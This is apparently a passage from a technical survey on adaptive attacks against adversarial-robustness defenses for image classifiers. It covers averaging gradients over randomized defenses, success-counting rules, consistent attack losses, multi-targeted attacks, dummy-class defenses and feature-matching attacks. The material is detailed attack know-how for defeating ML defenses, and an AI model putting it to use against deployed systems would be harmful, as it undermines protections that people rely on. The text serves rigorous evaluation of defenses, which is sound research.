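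Finally, they built an attack that changes neighboring pixels together, because noise hides such smooth changes less well. It reduced accuracy to at most 3.1%, even under majority voting. The attack limits changes by visual similarity rather than by a norm, so its success doesn't refute claims about ℓ∞ robustness. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on two standard purifiers, which kept 0% accuracy, and on two newer ones, which kept 85% and 90%. After MimicDiffusion, accuracy that high is a reason to check that the gradient reached the input through every path in the newer purifiers.

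Exact gradients have since become practical on large inputs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) purifies screenshots of web pages for AI agents, and its attack differentiates through every denoising step with checkpointing and uses BPDA only for JPEG. The paper's own checks show that this doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Running the attack longer lowered the accuracy of one purifier by 2.5 points and of another by 15, so the attack on the second had not converged. At a budget of 128/255, the two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy, which fails the gray-image check from the 2019 guidelines unless guessing alone scores that well.

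### Complicated defenses that seemed to hold

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven defenses against adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a person invisible to software that locates objects in images. The attacker can change the patch without limit but can't change the rest of the picture. Adaptive attacks easily got past several defenses, but defenses with complex or random parts were relatively robust.

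Zheng and colleagues' two main examples are PAD, which uses a large model for outlining objects, and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model. They say PAD resists attacks because its gradients are difficult to optimize, and DIFFender because its randomness complicates the attack. Both explanations describe gradient masking, which makes effective patches harder to find but doesn't show that none exist. Diffusion purifiers looked strong for the same reasons until attackers had working gradients.

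Running time adds to the doubt. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 1,000 attack steps on a single image would need more than eight hours for the forward passes alone. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing down an attack does not make a defense more robust. DIFFender's resistance was also low to begin with. Against ordinary patches, the detectors it protected averaged 56.2 on the usual 100-point accuracy scale, compared with 76.5 for the best defense and 30.7 for no defense.

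Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for two other defenses, Zmask and Jedi. Zmask looks for abnormally strong activity inside the network, and Jedi looks for areas of the image with unusually dense, irregular detail. An attacker can penalize either property in the loss and suppress it with ordinary gradient descent. But they argue that patches need these properties to work, so a patch that hides them also loses much of its effect on the detector.

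## Attacking defenses that act at random

Averaging the gradient over many random draws (EOT) usually works against a randomized defense, but the attacker has to average in the right place and decide what counts as a successful attack when the model's output for the same input can vary.

### Averaging at every step

Let r stand for all the random numbers drawn in one run, pᵣ for the probability of drawing them, and Lᵣ(x) for the attacker's loss on that run. The attacker can't know r in advance, so a sensible goal is a high average loss:

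E[Lᵣ(x)] = Σ pᵣ · Lᵣ(x)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities are constants, so

∇E[Lᵣ(x)] = Σ pᵣ · ∇Lᵣ(x) = E[∇Lᵣ(x)]

At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defense n times on the current image, averages the n gradients, and steps in the direction of the average. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this works for randomness anywhere in the model, including inside the network.

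An attack can sometimes break a random defense with little averaging, as random resizing and padding shows. This defense, which Xie and colleagues proposed for ImageNet in 2018, rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. There are only 12,528 combinations of size and position, and an attacker can sample them. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack over many combinations as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack optimized one image against a small, fixed set and left 32.8% accuracy, because it overfitted to that set. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step and reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255.

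The derivation assumes that changing the image doesn't change the probabilities. If it does, the true gradient has a second term, Σ Lᵣ · ∇pᵣ, which plain EOT omits. This applies to stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 10 draws per step and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradient explode. Their attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, but they measured both figures on a faulty copy of the defense, which the 2020 erratum corrected.

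### How many draws

PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across random draws, with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. Averaging n draws divides the standard deviation by √n, so the chance of getting the right sign is Φ(0.2 · √n), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Draws per step | Chance of the right sign |
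|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 40 | 90% |
| 100 | 98% |

Taking many steps also averages out the noise. With one draw per step, the pixel in this example moves the right way 58% of the time and the wrong way 42% of the time. After 100 small steps, it has drifted 16 steps in the right direction on average, and it ends up on the right side of its starting point more than 90% of the time. With large steps, the pixel keeps hitting the edge of the budget, and clipping discards much of the drift.

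Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested this on defenses that earlier attackers had broken with EOT. They attacked without EOT, using one random draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

| Defense | With EOT (steps × draws) | Success | Without EOT (steps) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
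| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all (not random; averaged over nearby points) | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |

These defenses were not random enough to stop ordinary PGD, and EOT had made them look harder to break than they were. The result for stochastic activation pruning may be affected by the fault in the 2018 copy, since Gao and colleagues worked from the earlier attackers' code.

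EOT did help against stronger randomness. When the defense added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images, a targeted attack with 100 steps of 10 draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw. Both attacks computed 1,000 gradients. Gao and colleagues therefore advise tuning a standard attack first. Anyone who wants to claim that a defense is robust should then increase both steps and draws until accuracy stops falling.

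### Averaging in the wrong place

Mixup Inference averages the model's logits over 15 blends, each 60% the input and 40% a random image that the model assigns to a different class. Its designers attacked it by computing perturbations in full and then averaging them, which reduced accuracy to about 57%. An attack not adapted to the defense had reduced it to 63.4%. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a warning, since an adaptive attack should do much better than a non-adaptive one.

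Their own attack, which drew fresh blends in each of 50 PGD steps, reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the base model's. It needed no extra averaging because the defense already averages 15 draws, so its gradient is averaged over them too.

Averaging the gradients within each step works better than averaging finished perturbations. The gradients in a step are all computed at the same point, and the next step can correct the errors of the last. Averaging finished perturbations works badly because noise leads each run to a different point, and no run computes a gradient at the average of those points.

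Restarting a noisy attack, as in ME-Net's original evaluation, doesn't reduce the noise in each step, and it makes it easy to choose an image that succeeded only by chance. Suppose ten restarts each produce an image that fools the defense 30% of the time. If the attacker tries each image once, there is a 97% chance that at least one will appear to work. In a fair test, the attacker picks the image with the highest success rate over many random draws of the defense, then measures that image's success rate again on new draws.

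Within each step, the attacker can average the losses or average the model's outputs and compute one loss from them. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found a large difference on a defense modeled on BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which applies a random series of changes to each image, such as blurring, cropping and shifting colors. Their version used only differentiable transformations, and they tuned its settings to make it as robust as they could. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ordinary EOT left the defense with 70.8% accuracy at 16/255, while their attack left it with 6.3%.

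Unlike ordinary EOT, the attack averaged the logits before computing a margin loss, gave less weight to gradients that passed through certain layers, and added momentum. Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gains to less noisy gradients. Cross-entropy, the loss in ordinary EOT, also has a gradient close to zero on draws that the model still gets confidently right, which are the ones the attack most needs to change.

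The improved attack needed over 1,000 steps to level off. On CIFAR-10 it gained much less, cutting accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%, so ordinary EOT is not always much weaker.

The original BaRT evaluation had a different weakness. It took its gradients from small networks, each trained to imitate one transformation. In Sitawarin and colleagues' re-creation of BaRT, this attack left accuracy at 52.3%. Treating every transformation as the identity left it at 36.5%, and using true gradients wherever they existed left it at 25.2%. The imitating networks could move information only about ten pixels, so they couldn't reproduce a crop.

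The average score is sometimes the wrong target for an attack. Suppose a defense picks one of two models at random for each query. Moving an input by u gives the first model a score of 0.05 − u and the second a score of 0.05 + u, and each model is correct while its score is positive. The average score is 0.05 for every u, so its gradient is zero and gives EOT no direction to follow. But moving the input by 0.1 in either direction fools one of the models, so the attack succeeds on half of all queries. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows theoretically that adaptive PGD gives a false sense of security for ensembles of this kind. Under the paper's purpose-built attack, ARC, these ensembles were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained models.

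### Counting success when the answer changes

An adversarial image might fool a randomized defense on three queries out of ten. The table shows how much the counting rule affects whether the attack counts as a success, assuming that the runs are independent and that every wrong answer names the same class.

| Average success rate per query | At least once in ten | Ten out of ten | Majority vote of 101 runs |
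|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 0.6% | 98% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% | over 99.9% |

Submitting each image once is enough if the defense answers only once and the test set is large, because the random variation averages out across images. Averaging over several runs estimates the same quantity with less noise. Sitawarin and colleagues generated each image once, tested it with ten random seeds and reported the mean. This is fair to both attacker and defender if the real attacker also gets only one try.

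If an attack counts as successful only when the defense misclassifies the input in all ten trials, the rule heavily favors the defender, so a break under it is hard to dispute. Athalye and colleagues still reduced accuracy to 0% for random resizing and padding, and to below 10% for stochastic activation pruning with a perturbation bound of 0.031. An attack that fails this test may still fool the defense on most queries, so its failure doesn't show that the defense is robust.

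A majority vote shows only whether the attack or the defense won more than half the runs, and hides how often each won. It also changes the defense, so an evaluator should use it only if the deployed system votes. The number of votes also matters. According to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, one run is enough for most defenses with little randomness, but random cropping needs 30, and BaRT and heavy noise need 500 or more.

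Counting a single error as a success favors the attacker. It also inflates the attack's success rate if the defense makes random errors on clean images, as the generative classifier does. At a 5% error rate, ten queries with clean images produce at least one error 40% of the time.

That rule is still right for systems where an attacker can easily retry, such as a spam filter. If a defense classifies an image correctly with probability p, it gets N queries in a row right with probability pᴺ. At p = 99%, this probability is 37% for 100 queries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this effect the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker.

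AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be luck when the defense acts at random. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced one such defense to 6.3% accuracy. Against the same defense, AutoAttack with EOT left accuracy at 85.5%, and its special mode for random defenses left it at 88.6%, almost the same as on clean images.

### Whether randomness adds robustness

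Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing gets its apparent robustness from the mistakes it introduces. In their simplest model, an input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution centered on −1 or +1, depending on its class, and the classifier returns the number's sign. The attacker can move the number by 1. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

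| Classifier | Correct on clean inputs | Share of those that survive attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained for it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Retrained, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Multiplying the two columns gives robust accuracy as it is usually defined, over all inputs. The result is 50% in every row, so the random shift added nothing at this budget, even though the defense appears to help in the second row and to help less as clean accuracy recovers. Gao and colleagues saw the same trade-off on real images. After they trained a model on images processed by a reduced version of BaRT, attacks succeeded almost every time.

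Lucas and colleagues fixed the random seeds of three defenses and attacked both the fixed and random versions with PGD. One was randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. With five or more copies, the two versions were equally robust. A purifier built on an energy-based model was also about as robust either way. They conclude that the robustness of these defenses doesn't come from randomness. That is doubtful for the third defense, DiffPure, because its accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with a fixed seed, and a stronger fixed-noise attack by Liu and Wei reduced it to 23.7%.

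Liu and Wei regard EOT as insufficient against diffusion purification because it optimizes a perturbation for the average over many random draws, while the test uses a single draw. The perturbations EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with those optimized for the draw used in the test. But the low correlation may only mean that no single perturbation works on most draws, in which case an attacker who has to choose a perturbation before the draw can't do much better than EOT.

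Randomness has clearer benefits in two other settings. It hinders attackers who can make only a few queries, because they have to compare noisy answers, although Gao and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to work out the preprocessing and average over the randomness locally. It is also the basis of randomized smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee that the majority answer won't change within a certain distance of an image. The guarantee requires random noise, so it no longer holds if the noise is generated from a known, fixed seed.

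Certified guarantees matter more when the available attacks are weak. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a strong attack that reduced the robustness of most deterministic text defenses to nearly 0%, while several randomized defenses stayed above 60%. The paper treats the 60% as a loose upper bound and recommends certified lower bounds alongside it.

Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible and, where it can't be avoided, also testing a deterministic version of the defense. With a deterministic version, the evaluator can also run a brute-force check by picking a few directions around an image and trying a grid of points along them. On k-winners-take-all, the grid found adversarial examples for 95% of the images known to have one in the tested directions, while a single run of PGD found them for 63%. On an undefended model, the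 grid found them for 98% and PGD for 92%.

Recent tests of random defenses still leave room for doubt. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports results for AutoAttack's random mode with EOT, PGD with 10 to 100 steps, and Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. Accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, which the paper takes as a sign that the gradients were informative, but it may equally mean that 100 steps were too few. Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 86.8% to 81.8%, but randomness in the scores hampers attacks that rely on them. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) avoids these difficulties by using randomness only in training, when the graphics chip runs at reduced voltage and makes occasional errors. The trained network is deterministic, so an attacker can use ordinary PGD on it.

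## Writing a loss that encodes the defense's decision rule

A good gradient doesn't help if it belongs to the wrong loss. The usual losses assume that a defense returns the class with the highest logit, but some defenses take a vote, look for the nearest of several fixed points, or reject the input. For these, the attacker writes a new loss in four steps:

1. Write the exact condition for success, using the pseudocode of the defense.
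2. Turn it into one number that is positive if the attack has succeeded and negative if it hasn't.
3. Check that raising the number always brings success closer, by looking for two possible outputs where the loss prefers the one that fails.
4. Print the gradient on a few images and check that it isn't zero or close to it.

Step 2 is mostly mechanical. A condition "A is greater than B" becomes the number A − B. If two conditions must both hold, they are combined by taking the smaller of their numbers. If either is enough, the larger is used. In the table, y is the true class, Zᵢ is the logit of class i, and K is the number of classes.

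| How the defense decides | Number that is positive when the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Highest logit | maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ − Z_y |
| Nearest fixed point μᵢ to the image's features g | ‖g − μ_y‖² − minᵢ≠y ‖g − μᵢ‖² |
| Majority of three models, two classes | 0.5 − (median of the three true-class probabilities) |
| Highest logit, then a check that this class's detector score hᵢ is at least τ | max over t ≠ y of min(Z_t − maxᵢ≠t Zᵢ, h_t − τ) |
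| Highest of 2K logits, where y and y + K both count as class y | maxᵢ∉{y, y+K} Zᵢ − max(Z_y, Z_y+K) |

These numbers reliably show whether an attack succeeded, but some are hard to optimize because a maximum or minimum passes the gradient through only one of its terms at a time. Attackers often smooth the maximum or minimum, or optimize its terms in separate runs.

### Gradients of usable size

A loss can represent the right goal and still be hard to optimize. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0 and every other class has a logit of −200. Softmax gives each of the others a probability of about exp(−200), or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so these probabilities round to zero and the true class gets exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if it is the true class, so every entry is zero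 and PGD doesn't change the input.

Cross-entropy also causes trouble when logits are less extreme, because its gradient varies far more in size than that of the margin loss. PGD removes this difference by using only the sign of each gradient component, as long as none rounds to zero. An attack that uses cross-entropy without taking signs makes its smallest steps where the model is most confident. Tramèr and colleagues describe one evaluation in which an attack without signs succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the margin loss.

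In defensive distillation, the logits are too large because the network trains with them divided by a temperature T and runs without the division. An attacker can divide the logits by T again to restore the function the network learned. This can't change any label, because the order of the logits stays the same.

Another option is to rescale the logits separately for each image. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with an existing loss called MIFPE, which divides all logits by the gap between the two highest and treats that gap as a constant when differentiating. If the true class has a logit of 0 and the other nine classes have logits of −200, these become 0 and −1. The true class then has a probability of 0.23 instead of one that rounds to 1, and cross-entropy has a normal gradient. Taking logarithms at the wrong point in the code can cause the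 same rounding, as happened in the defense based on error-correcting codes.

### Losses that prefer the wrong image

A loss is consistent if a better value always means the attack is closer to success. Averaging the outputs of a voting ensemble gives an inconsistent loss. If three models vote between two classes, an attacker can lower the average probability of the true class by making an already fooled model more confident in the wrong class, which doesn't bring the attack any closer to changing the majority vote.

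| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.63 | Wrong class wins |
| Image B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38 | True class wins |

The attacker's loss ranks image B, which fails, as better than image A, which succeeds. More steps or restarts don't help, because even a perfect search would return B. Using the median as the loss fixes this, because the attack succeeds whenever the median is below 0.5, and the median is 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B.

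The average can be misleading only when it is between one third and two thirds. The true class needs two models above 0.5 to win, so it always loses when the average is below one third and always wins when the average is above two thirds. The inconsistency therefore doesn't affect an attack strong enough to push the average close to zero.

That probably explains why the averaged loss, though inconsistent, reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a consistent loss would reduce it to 0%, or succeed at half the budget. The attacker tests the finished images on the real vote, so an inconsistent loss can't make a failed attack look successful. The attacker therefore needs to replace the loss only if the attack stops making progress.

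Plain cross-entropy has the same flaw in a milder form. Suppose there are three classes and the first is the true one. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a correct label with a loss of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong label with a lower loss, 0.80. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong label and a loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct one. Between those values, the label depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability.

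The margin loss matches the ordinary decision rule exactly, but gradient descent can still get stuck on it. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares PGD attacks that use cross-entropy, the margin loss and a rescaled margin loss. The margin loss was the most reliable on average but sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching from cross-entropy to one of the other two losses during a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average.

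### One run for each wrong class

An untargeted margin loss can get an attack stuck because it pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if that class can't overtake the correct one within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker can shift a single input by any δ between −1 and 1. The first of two wrong classes trails the true class by 1 − 0.7δ, and the second trails it by 1 + 1.2δ. At δ = 1 the first still trails by 0.3, so it can never win. At δ = −1 the second leads by 0.2. The margin loss rises in both directions from δ = 0, so a run that starts above zero climbs to δ = 1 and fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

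Gowal, Uesato and colleagues avoid this with a multi-targeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). They run PGD once towards each wrong class t, with the loss Z_t − Z_y, and keep the best result. In the example, the run towards the second class goes left from any starting point, so two runs always succeed.

Maximizing Z_t − Z_y separately for each wrong class t provably finds the best possible attack if the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the perturbation budget. Each difference is then linear, so gradient steps can't get stuck before reaching its maximum. The margin loss is the largest of these differences and can have several separate peaks, so gradient steps can get stuck at a lower one. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an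 adversarial example. When only one wrong class was within reach, it succeeded on 92.39%. Robust models tend to leave fewer classes within reach, so this failure should be more common on the models that need the most careful testing.

Adversarially trained deep networks are often nearly linear around an image. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, Gowal and colleagues measured 44.51% accuracy under tuned PGD and 44.05% under the multi-targeted attack, with each attack using 180,000 gradient steps per image. On a second network, trained with TRADES, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. Ordinary PGD did slightly better on Mądry's MNIST network, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the multi-targeted attack. That network is much less linear around its images, so using many random starts mattered more than choosing targets.

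ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, but the attacker can restrict the runs to the few with the highest logits. Targeting even two classes beat ordinary PGD with the same amount of compute. Under ordinary PGD, a network with added denoising layers appeared more robust than the same network without them, but under the multi-targeted attack the two were about equally robust.

These gains are small because PGD already works well on such networks. Multi-targeted attacks help more when a defense's decision rule makes an untargeted loss hard to write.

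### Max-Mahalanobis: aiming at the class centers

*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) fixes one point μᵢ for each class before training. Training minimizes ½‖g(x) − μ_y‖², which pulls the features g(x) of each image towards the point μ_y for its class y. The defense returns the class whose point is nearest to g(x). The points, called Max-Mahalanobis centers, all lie at distance 10 from the origin and are as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the squared distance between any two is 2 × 100 × (1 + 1/9), or about 222.

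When Tramèr and colleagues printed the logits, the largest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. These values fit logits equal to negative squared distances, since an image's features lie close to their own center and about 222 from the rest. The pattern reminded them of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a constant. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031 fell only from 24% to 18%. This small improvement in the attack confirmed that the logits were part of the problem.

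They then dropped softmax and minimized the distance that the defense actually uses:

‖g(x′) − μ_t‖²

The attack minimized the distance between the input's features and μ_t, the center of a wrong class t. Running it for each wrong class and keeping the best result cut accuracy to under 0.5%. The centers are about 14.9 apart, so once the features are within 7.4 of μ_t, no other center can be nearer. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the loss gets close to its minimum.

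Pang and colleagues describe two adaptive attacks and report results for them, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contains no analysis of such attacks. The untargeted attack pushes the features away from the true class's center. This objective is inconsistent because it can increase without changing the label. For example, if the features move from μ_y to 3μ_y, their squared distance from the true center grows from 0 to 400, but their squared distance from every other center is then about 1,067, so the true center is still the nearest.

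Their targeted version minimizes ½‖g(x′) − μ_t‖². Except for the factor of one half, this is the loss that later broke the defense. With 50 steps it left 26.6% accuracy, slightly more than the untargeted version's 24.8%. The main difference from the later attack seems to be that they aimed at one target per image, while Tramèr and colleagues aimed at all nine. If each target failed independently 26.6% of the time, all nine would fail on fewer than one image in 100,000. The failures are surely not independent, but trying every class could still account for most of the gap between the two attacks' results.

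### Asymmetrical adversarial training: the right detector

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train one detector per class to give low scores to images of other classes, even under attack. The integrated version of their defense uses an ordinary classifier to pick a label, then rejects the image if the detector for that label gives a score below a threshold τ. The generative version has no separate classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, unless that score is below τ, in which case it rejects the image.

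In both versions, the attacker needs a wrong label and a high score from the detector for that same label.

Yin and colleagues first used a combined loss based on Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attacks on detectors, but it got stuck, with the classifier switching between the true label and a wrong one while the detector scores stayed very low. They replaced it with a loss that first fools the classifier and then targets the detectors. Tramèr and colleagues thought the evaluation had done everything right and expected the defense to hold, until they looked closely at the second stage. The table gives both sets of losses, written so that the attacker maximizes them.

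| Version | Loss from the original paper | Corrected loss, for each target t | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ − Z_y while the label is y, then maxᵢ≠y hᵢ | Z_t − maxᵢ≠t Zᵢ while this is below κ, then h_t | 30% → 11% |
| Generative | maxᵢ≠y hᵢ | h_t − maxᵢ≠t hᵢ while this is below κ, then h_t | 55% → 37% |

The original loss can improve without helping an attack on the integrated version. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image of a dog as "cat", the cat detector gives −3, the truck detector gives 2, and the threshold is 0. The loss is 2, the highest score from any wrong class's detector. Raising the truck score to 4 improves the loss, but the defense uses only the cat detector's score and still rejects the image. In the generative version, the loss can improve while the true class's score rises just as fast, which leaves the label unchanged.

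Yin and colleagues also tried the margin loss and cross-entropy on the detector scores and found both much weaker than their own loss. This is probably because an attack can improve either loss by lowering the true class's score, which may leave the new top-scoring class below τ.

Tramèr and colleagues fix a target label t so that the attack only has to raise one detector's score, h_t. They decided against repairing the integrated version by raising the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current label, because that label can change during the attack, which wastes any work on the previous detector. The small constant κ sets a minimum lead for the target label so that the misclassification isn't too fragile. If the lead falls below κ while the attack is raising h_t, the loss returns to its first stage. Using stages also avoids combining the two goals in a weighted sum, which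 would need a suitable weight.

The attack used 100 PGD steps for each of the nine targets, at a budget of 8/255 and with 5% of clean images rejected. Neither version fell to 0%, and Tramèr and colleagues give four reasons for stopping there:

- The defense is simple and has no part that would be expected to mask gradients.
- Maximizing a detector's score without a budget produces recognizable images of its class, as it does in other robust models.
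- The attack is simple, so it is less likely to contain mistakes or waste its budget on side goals.
- Doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

These are good reasons to expect no large further drop, but they don't rule one out. The last check shows that the search had converged on this loss, which can also happen when the loss is inconsistent. An attack without a budget is a better test for inconsistency. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the original loss for the generative version could fail even without a budget. They leave a further reduction as an exercise, especially for that version.

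### Dummy classes: a rule with two right answers

The standard success test is wrong for the most recently broken defense, which comes from *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The defense gives the network two outputs per class, a real one and a "dummy". For CIFAR-10, the network has 20 logits, and output y + 10 is the dummy for class y. During adversarial training, the target for a clean image puts 75% of the probability on its real class and 25% on the dummy, while the target for an attacked image puts all of it on the dummy. At inference, the defense maps a dummy back to its real class, so either of the correct class's two outputs gives the correct answer.

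Adding this to Mądry's form of adversarial training raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 82.92% to 88.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 46.74% to 58.61%. With most defenses, by contrast, raising one of these accuracies lowers the other.

A standard attack treats an image as misclassified when any other logit exceeds the true class's logit. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4, its dummy has 6, and the best of the remaining outputs has 3. The standard margin is 6 − 4 = 2, so the attack seems to have succeeded, but the defense maps the dummy back to the correct class. The right margin compares the best remaining output with the higher of the true and dummy logits, which gives 3 − 6 = −3. Any further progress on the standard margin raises the dummy logit, which is the effect the training was designed to produce. An attack that stops at its first apparent success also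 returns an image that the defense still classifies correctly.

Yu and colleagues therefore push both outputs down together. With the logits rescaled as in MIFPE, their loss is

α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K)

where CE(i) is the cross-entropy loss with i as the correct answer. The weight α is 1 / (1 + exp(−c(Z_y − Z_y+K))), and the attack treats it as a constant when differentiating. The larger of the two logits gets more of the weight, and c sets how sharply the weight shifts between them. With c = 1 and no rescaling, the gradient is exactly that of −log(p_y + p_y+K), or ordinary cross-entropy with the two outputs merged into one class. An attacker could therefore start with that simpler loss.

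Yu and colleagues found that a smooth weight, with c around 2, worked better than one that switches abruptly. An abrupt switch leaves only one cross-entropy term active at a time, and the attack can improve that term by raising the other output of the pair.

Several attacks ran for 100 steps with the same step sizes and momentum, so the differences between the first three columns of results are due to the choice of loss.

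| Training method with dummy classes, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | New loss | AutoAttack | New loss, with targets, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 62.71% | 73.03% | 32.01% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 57.81% | 58.23% | 40.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 63.80% | 74.90% | 34.04% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

The margin loss did worst in every row, probably because it raises only the strongest other output, which is usually the dummy. Cross-entropy also raises the remaining classes a little. Against the first model, the new loss lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. A figure in the same paper gives somewhat different accuracies for that model (35.60% after 100 steps and 26.42% after 1,000), but the conclusion is the same.

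Wang and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows about the dummies, and tested ten-step PGD aimed at a randomly chosen real or dummy class. The model kept about 70% accuracy, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack, so they concluded that targeted attacks were no more dangerous. But a single random target is a weak test, and they didn't report trying every class and keeping the best result.

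They also argue that white-box knowledge covers the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the mapping from dummy classes to real classes, which a defender could shuffle. That contradicts the usual white-box assumption that the attacker knows the whole defense. A shuffled mapping should also be easy to recover. Training gives each clean image's dummy class a quarter of the probability, so an attacker could run some clean images of one class and see which dummy output is consistently high.

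The new attack also reverses the comparison with ordinary adversarial training. Without dummy classes, the three training methods in the table keep 46.74%, 46.70% and 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, so adding them made the models 7 to 17 points less robust.

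## Matching the internal features of another input

The more conditions a defense's decision rule has, the harder it is to write a loss for it. In a feature attack, the attacker picks a guide, which is a clean input from another class that the defense already accepts, and changes the image until the network's internal activations resemble the guide's. The attacker doesn't have to write the rule into the loss.

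Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced the method. Let φ(x) be the list of activations at a chosen layer, x the original image and xₜ the guide. The attack solves

minimize ‖φ(x′) − φ(xₜ)‖² such that no value of x′ differs from x by more than ε

PGD can do this with only the loss replaced, and the attacker has to compute φ(xₜ) only once.

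Sabour and colleagues tested this attack on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, with 100 random pairs of images and a budget of 10/255. They matched the 4,096 numbers in a late layer. CaffeNet gave none of the attacked images their original label and gave 95% the guide's label, although the loss doesn't include labels. In 71% of cases, the attacked image also had the same three nearest neighbors at that layer as the guide. Images from an attack on the label alone did not lie among natural images in this way.

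### Which checks a match defeats

Suppose a defense computes a label, a confidence score and several detector scores from φ(x), so that each is a function h(φ(x)). If φ(x′) equals φ(xₜ), then h(φ(x′)) equals h(φ(xₜ)) for every h, including checks the attacker doesn't know about.

In practice the match is only approximate, but it doesn't have to be exact. If the guide's top logit leads the next by m, any logits within a distance of m/√2 of the guide's give the same label. With a lead of 10, the logits can be off by about 7. Detectors may tolerate less error, so it helps to choose a guide that passes them by a wide margin. A detector that rejects 5% of clean images also rejects 5% of possible guides, which the attacker can discard.

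An attacked image that matches the guide at one layer may still fail a check that uses other information, such as its pixels, an earlier layer, a second network or a noisy copy. Sabour and colleagues counted the units active for either the attacked image or its original, and measured what fraction were active for both. This overlap was 12% at the matched layer and 78% at the first layer, so the early layers still represent the original image while the late ones represent the guide.

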